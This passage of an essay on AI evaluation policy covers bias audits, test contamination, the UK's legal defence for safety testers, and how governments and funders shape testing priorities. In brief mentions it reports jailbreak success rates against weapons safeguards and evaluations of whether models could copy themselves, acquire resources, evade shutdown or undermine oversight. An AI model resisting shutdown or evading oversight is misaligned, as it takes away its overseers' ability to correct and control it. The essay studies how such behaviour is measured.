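Personal data are a particular problem for bias audits. To find out whether a benefits office treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs to know the claimants' ethnicity, which European data protection law classes as especially sensitive. Removing names may not make the records anonymous, because age, postcode and illness could together identify a claimant. Even the AI Incident Database, which uses public sources, limits the personal details it repeats. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to write "elderly scam victims" when a news story names the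 victims but the names add nothing.

Training on test items is a problem for both communities, because a model may learn the expected answers without behaving any better elsewhere. Designers can check for this if they keep some items private, as MLCommons does with half of AILuminate. Suppose they divide 2,000 items at random into two equal halves and publish one half. A model then passes 95% of the public items and 80% of the private ones. The standard error of the gap is:

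√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 15-point gap is about ten times as large, so chance can't explain it. The developer probably trained the model on the public items, perhaps by accident.

### The UK's testing defence

The law has prevented researchers from directly testing whether image models will produce child abuse imagery. Someone in the UK who asks a model for such material may commit a crime if its safeguards fail. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged in November 2025 that companies were legally blocked from such testing or took a significant legal risk by doing it. They therefore could not confirm that their safeguards worked. Most relied on indirect methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

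The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. That was about 265 times as many as in 2024, based on figures in the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The government responded with a legal defence for authorised testers, which it first planned to limit to child abuse material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) explained that new clauses would extend the defence to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent. The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and section 111, which deals with testing, came into force on 29 June.

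Section 111 allows a minister to create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Until that happens, it does not protect any tester. There was no sign of such regulations by August 2026, so the legal obstacle apparently remained.

The regulations may set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The minister could also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, and will help design the safeguards. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so it would not stop a company from releasing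 a model that nobody had tested in this way.

### Openness and secrecy

Openness is useful in practice because outsiders find mistakes. Batzner and colleagues could trace a model's poor score on one test to blank answers only because they were able to compare the answers item by item. The people a test concerns also need to read it before they can object to it. A speaker of a dialect might notice that the test sentences are caricatures of it. Without such checks, an evaluator could describe an easy test as demanding.

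Governments accept much of this argument. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions in a network of nine countries and the European Union. The network's members agree that evaluators should describe their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results. They have not settled which details evaluators should withhold because publishing them could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

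Secrecy is easier to justify when publication would do lasting harm. An auditor can find a mistake in a secret test years later, but nobody can withdraw a recipe for a pathogen once people have copied it. However, this argument seldom applies to a whole test. The question may contain only textbook material, while the scoring guide lists the steps that beginners get wrong and the model's best answer explains how to do them. Testers could publish the question and keep the scoring guide and the answer private. They should have to justify secrecy for each part, since it is easier to withhold everything.

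Secrecy also does more damage when the two communities distrust each other. Near-term harm researchers who suspect that weapons tests exaggerate the danger have good reason to examine the tests, but they may be among the people the testers are least likely to invite.

### Three tiers of access

Testers could deal with these conflicting needs by sorting their material into tiers, each with its own rules on who may see it:

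| Tier | Suitable material | What the public can check | What stays hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Harmless items, such as matched loan applications, and old items that testers have replaced | Every item and scoring rule and, with access to the model, the result | Whether developers trained the model on the items |
| Items for vetted researchers | Records about people and many weapons-related items | Who had access, under what rules, and what they reported | The items and the model's answers |
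| Sealed items with published methods | The most dangerous material and items that must stay out of training data | The stated method, the arithmetic and whether other tests give similar results | Whether the items are any good and whether the judge scored them correctly |

#### Vetted researchers

Vetted researchers could read the items, rescore the answers and repeat the test. They might work on a secure computer and take away only results that a reviewer had checked for personal or dangerous details. Everyone else would have to trust their reports, which would be easier if the vetted researchers included people from both communities.

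The communities could share the vetting process, including identity checks, security training and penalties for leaks. But each collection should require its own permission, because a biologist who studies pathogen questions doesn't need to read benefit claimants' files. The UK's plan for authorised testers, which includes named organisations, written conditions and fines, is a possible model. Permission for child abuse imagery would have to remain separate, since a university or an evaluator can't authorise anyone to break the criminal law.

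#### Sealed items

Gray Swan's private test items belong in this tier. In the company's results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. An outsider can see that Gemini's safeguards failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's on the chemical test, but can't tell whether the answers contained correct chemistry.

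Outsiders would not need to see every item to check that a test had not changed. Before the test, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the items, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the evaluator had not replaced difficult items with easy ones.

Outsiders could also calibrate a sealed test by submitting models with known faults, such as one that insults a particular ethnic group or one that refuses every request. If such a model gets an excellent score, the test has missed the fault. Weber's objection to calibration still applies.

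Finally, an auditor could read a random sample of the test items. If 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty item (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). Two auditors, one from each community, could read the same 60 items and publish how many each considered faulty. The sample would not reveal topics that the test leaves out, so the evaluator should also publish the number of items on each topic.

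## Who would control shared evaluation, and what are the objections?

Someone has to choose a shared test's topics, store its private items and decide which researchers may see those items. Government institutes already do much of this work, and they have better access to unreleased models than most universities. But since 2025 governments have changed what their institutes measure, usually giving less priority to research on discrimination.

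### How governments redrew the line

#### The United Kingdom

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new name reflected the institute's concern with national security risks. His department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and a funding competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government offered up to £400,000 when it launched the competition in 2023, less than 1% of the institute's current annual funding.

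Kyle's priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and danger from the models themselves, so the change did not simply favour future catastrophes over present harms. Almost nobody defends any of these, whereas people often disagree about what counts as discrimination. Kyle (2025) made this distinction himself in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, when he said that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Bias tests need a contestable definition, but so do tests for deception, which the institute can still run.

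Kyle also maintained that the institute had always had these priorities. In Fortune, Meyer (2025) quotes its chair, Ian Hogarth, as insisting that the focus had been on security "from the start", but also notes that the original institute was partly concerned with societal risks such as misinformation and bias. Security may well have taken up most of the staff's time, but the remit had included bias and no longer did.

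In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, criticised the agency's change of focus. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that often criticises AI companies, objected instead to the agency's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using advanced models in defence creates its own security risks, which restoring the work on bias would not address.

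#### The United States

In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The centre would be the AI industry's main contact in government and would test models under voluntary agreements. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American models with foreign ones, and oppose unnecessary regulation of American technology abroad.

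This remit includes neither discrimination nor loss of control. The word "demonstrable" could exclude much of what catastrophic risk researchers worry about, because they have to argue from artificial experiments. The centre looks for covert, malicious behaviour, but the remit mentions this only for the AI systems of America's adversaries.

By October 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is almost unchanged except that "SI" replaces "AI". The centre's independence has changed more:

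- **Leadership.** In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre had no permanent leader in November.
- **Publication.** In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relates. The pause was evidently not complete, because NIST still lists news of assessments of Chinese models, along with draft guidance on testing.
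- **Reporting lines.** Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics worry the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence wouldn't help outside researchers much if they couldn't read the results.

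#### The international network

In November 2024 ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members say that businesses and governments need sound measurements before they can trust and adopt AI. The new name also omits the word "safety", which the UK and US governments use to mean different things.

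The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators. It tells them to establish, before they run a test, why they are testing, exactly what they want to measure, and whether the test measures it. Researchers from either community could follow this advice. The document does not cover how to interpret results, which makes it easier for governments with different priorities to sign.

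It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. It covers the automated tests that new evaluators are likely to run first. One of its examples is a hiring program, which an employer might adjust either to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones. A near-term harm researcher would also ask whether the program misses strong candidates at the same rate for men and women.

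#### The European Union's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the developer is the first to assess whether any of these is serious enough to need full treatment.

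The first draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that month, and the European office of the civil rights group CDT objected that protection of fundamental rights should not be optional. The final code partly addressed these criticisms by requiring developers to consider such risks, but it did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list.

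The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, which supports leaving discrimination off the code's list, since weak models can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, which supports including it. Leaving discrimination off the list does not make it legal, because the Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring. But it does give the people with the best access to a new model less reason to look for discrimination.

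The table compares the British letter, the American remit and the code's compulsory list:

| Harm | UK institute | US centre | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Manipulation | Not named | Only foreign influence | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | Not named | Not compulsory |
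| Discrimination | Excluded | Not named | Not compulsory |

All three cover weapons and cyberattacks, but none firmly commits to covering discrimination. These changes have favored catastrophic risk researchers, but the American remit shows that a government can drop their concerns too.

### Who pays, and for what?

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on AI evaluation and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. New benchmarks had to test AI agents for abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, undermining human oversight or carrying out a complete cyberattack. The funder would also pay for general work on the science of evaluation if the results could apply to dangerous capabilities. A near-term harm researcher with a better way of estimating measurement error might therefore have qualified, but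 one with a new bias benchmark would not have.

Public-interest foundations also have large sums to spend. In October 2025 a group led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. These subjects are closer to what near-term harm researchers study, but paying for tests is not the programme's main purpose. Much of the money could go to training, advocacy or the arts, so the total is a poor guide to how many bias audits it will support.

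The UK government spends far more than the US government. ABC News puts the American centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a two-year loan. It puts British funding at almost six times that amount. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

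AI companies pay for most testing of their own models and don't publish comparable figures for it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up a fund of more than $10 million, mainly to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic called for outside evaluations in 2024, it gave priority to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models, but also asked for tests of bias, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

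| Funder | Known scale | What it mainly pays to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $0.2 million to $5 million per grant in its 2025 call | Capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Humanity AI foundations | $500 million over five years, for much more than testing | Effects on work, education, culture and democracy |
| UK institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Risks to security, including crime |
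| US centre | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Weapons and cyber risks, and foreign models |
| AI companies | Mostly unpublished | Their own models, with an emphasis on dangerous capabilities |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading. They show that catastrophic risk researchers can apply to several funders who specifically want tests, while near-term harm researchers depend more on funders who support testing among many other activities.

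That may change if more organisations have to buy tests of the AI they use. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a projection that the worldwide market for AI assurance could reach $276 billion by 2030. Employers and banks can already face discrimination claims, so they have a reason to buy bias audits. But a customer who wants to use a product may prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find fault with it.

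### Would the richer community set the agenda?

Inspect, the test software that both communities can use, comes from an institute that is no longer supposed to focus on bias. Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use Inspect, and several national institutes and independent evaluators already do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard, partly because this would give the institute "an ongoing role in shaping the field". A critic could object to that role because, if the institute decides which features to add, it will probably improve tests of hacking agents before tests of how officials use a benefits program.

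Near-term harm researchers could reply that refusing to share would not give them more money. Inspect is free, and anyone can copy and change it. A small group that uses it can spend its money on test items and on paying the people whose experiences it studies, instead of on software. If other users disliked where the institute took the project, they could continue with their own version, though they would need programmers to maintain it.

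The reply is more convincing for software than for funding and scores. The speech recognition programmes changed their field because funding depended on a common score. An equivalent today would be a funder who supported only projects that improved a joint "safety" score, or a regulator who accepted no other measure. The International Network's guidance warns of a less direct form of this pressure, in which automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score at the expense of what they want to know.

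This pressure affects both communities, because interviews with people who lost benefits and experiments on whether a model helps novices with laboratory work are both expensive and hard to automate. But catastrophic risk researchers have better-funded sponsors for such studies. NIST is already consulting on guidance for experiments that measure how much AI helps people. A shared project could reduce the imbalance by reserving part of its budget for studies that near-term harm researchers choose, including studies that don't use the shared software.

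### Do evaluations lend companies credibility without restraining them?

A company can advertise that independent experts tested its model even if those experts had no power to delay the release. Near-term harm researchers have long made this complaint about voluntary audits. Some people who fear extinction make it too, and they argue that testing reverses the burden of proof, because outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous when the company ought to show that its research is safe. They add that evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason to keep quiet, and that money spent on testing would do more good if spent on campaigning for laws.

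Recent events support part of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute lost access for 17 days and had no legal means of objecting.

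Transformer reports that in the United States, CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. No law requires the government or the companies to act on CAISI's findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not published it in September. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a company had to do to pass, or whether failing had any consequences.

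Evaluators can make a model safer even if they can't stop its release. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding several. Companies can fix such faults and usually want to, because jailbreaks embarrass them. Evaluations may also help critics get the laws they want. Enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities would require some way to tell whether a model exceeds it, and the EU's code already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to apply beyond the test conditions.

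These replies are strongest for faults that a company can fix cheaply. If the evidence suggested that a company should abandon a profitable model, a voluntary evaluator would have little leverage. Joint testing wouldn't give evaluators legal power, but it might make selective access harder, because a company that admitted only friendly testers would have to explain itself to both communities.

In a paper for the International Network, France's national institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. Evaluators could publish their answers before a test. If no result would change the decision, they should at least not let the company use their names in its publicity.

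### Would common tests make everyone miss the same faults?

Groups that share a test also share its mistakes, which is why the physicists at CERN built separate detectors. The network's guidance increases this risk by recommending that evaluators who compare models always use the same scoring criteria and graders, so that differences in scores reflect the models rather than the grading.

That is good advice within a single study, but across the field, other teams should rescore the same answers with different graders. Under the guidance, evaluators should also check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. People from both communities should do that checking, since they may notice different errors.

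The guidance is more flexible about prompts. To compare how models respond to the same customer, a researcher should give them identical prompts. To find out the most a model can do, the researcher should adapt the prompts to each model, since a model may fail only because the wording doesn't suit it. Near-term harm researchers would often want the first kind of test and catastrophic risk researchers the second. A standard that required identical prompts would therefore suit near-term harm researchers but give catastrophic risk researchers misleading results.

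Too much variety in tests can also be harmful. If every laboratory uses its own test, a company can quote whichever result is most flattering, and buyers can't compare products. Using a few common tests alongside many independent ones would limit both problems. The common tests would need to be replaced regularly, and no funder should treat a good score on them as a reason to stop investigating.

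### Would shared results change anyone's mind?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, among 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" group consisted of experts in relevant fields, and the "sceptical" group was mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The participants discussed the reasons for their views and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most reduce their disagreement.

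The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' was 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude from an evaluation that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. This figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely they are. A result that would narrow the gap by ten points but has a 10% chance of occurring contributes one point. A dramatic result could therefore change people's minds more than the average suggests, but nobody could count on getting one.

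The two groups disagreed less about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how quickly things would go wrong. No test of a current model can show what will happen over centuries. This helps to explain why the questions for 2030 achieved so little.

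The project is good evidence that deep disagreement may persist despite discussion and near-term forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the two research communities, because the sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters rather than people who study discrimination or labour. With only 22 participants, the medians also depend heavily on who took part. All the participants were arguing about the probability of a catastrophe, while near-term harm researchers may object more to the attention it receives.

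People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. That month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt. In November members of both teams published a joint statement, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", in the magazine Asterisk.

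They still disagreed about how soon much more powerful AI would arrive. But they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until then, and that the more powerful AI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They accepted that nobody yet knew how to align AI reliably with human intentions, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They also supported transparency, auditing and reporting by companies, and wanted governments to track the technology better.

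Those last proposals depend on evaluation infrastructure, and the authors could support them without first agreeing on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to see how AI performs in ordinary workplaces, and Kokotajlo would want to know how much it speeds up AI research. Reports from companies could provide both kinds of evidence. The statement covers only a few authors, who chose to look for common ground, and none of its main points concerns discrimination. Still, it is a better answer to the objection than the forecasting project is. Researchers can use a rival's data even if shared results rarely change anyone's mind.

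### Three ways to run shared evaluation

The two communities could give control to a neutral host, govern jointly with a veto for each side, or share software but run separate tests.

| | Neutral host | Joint governance with vetoes | Shared software, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An organisation outside both communities | A board on which either side can block a change | Each community, for its own tests |
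| Main advantage | Someone can look after private items and records for both | Neither side can rewrite the rules alone | Little need for trust |
| Likely failure | A government or donor changes the host's priorities | Deadlock, or tests only of harms that nobody disputes | The poorer side can't afford enough tests |
| If one side leaves | It keeps a copy, if the rules allow | The project probably ends | It copies the software and carries on |

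A neutral host works well when it has no stake in the result. National standards bodies are obvious candidates because they have experience in measurement and some public authority. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, which offers exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. But CAISSI is part of NIST, and its recent history shows how quickly politicians can replace a director or stop a publication. The UK institute lost its work on bias when a minister changed its remit, so even a host that treats every researcher fairly can lack the freedom to choose its subjects.

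The International Network would be harder for one government to redirect, though its members are all public bodies that answer to politicians. A non-profit with several funders might be safer. It would need long-term funding that no single donor could withdraw, a charter that names both present harms and catastrophic risks, and copies of its public records in more than one country.

Giving each side a veto would prevent either from changing the rules alone, but it would also let each obstruct the other. Near-term harm researchers could block a weapons test as alarmist, and catastrophic risk researchers could block a study of wages as irrelevant to safety. Even without such hostility, boards that need everyone's agreement tend to choose uncontroversial subjects, as AILuminate's working group did. A narrower veto would be more useful. It would let either side stop the board from deleting records,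 changing categories in old data or publishing a combined score, but would not let either side stop the other from adding a test.

The board's members would also be hard to choose. Neither community has an organisation that can represent all of its members, and many researchers belong to both communities or to neither. Reserving seats for two camps could reinforce a division that Bristow and colleagues already consider exaggerated. A board of only researchers would also leave out the migrants, artists and gig workers whom Gebru and colleagues wanted to include.

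Sharing software but not tests is closest to what already happens, and it keeps the tests mostly independent of each other. But it does the least to help researchers get funding and access to models. A near-term harm researcher with free software still can't test a model that the company won't provide, or pay for a year of interviews in benefits offices.

For ordinary tests, that is probably an acceptable drawback of avoiding a permanent committee. It would not work for things people can't freely copy, such as sealed test items, personal records and places inside AI companies. Those need a host, and the narrower veto would be most valuable there, because a researcher who lost access couldn't get it elsewhere.
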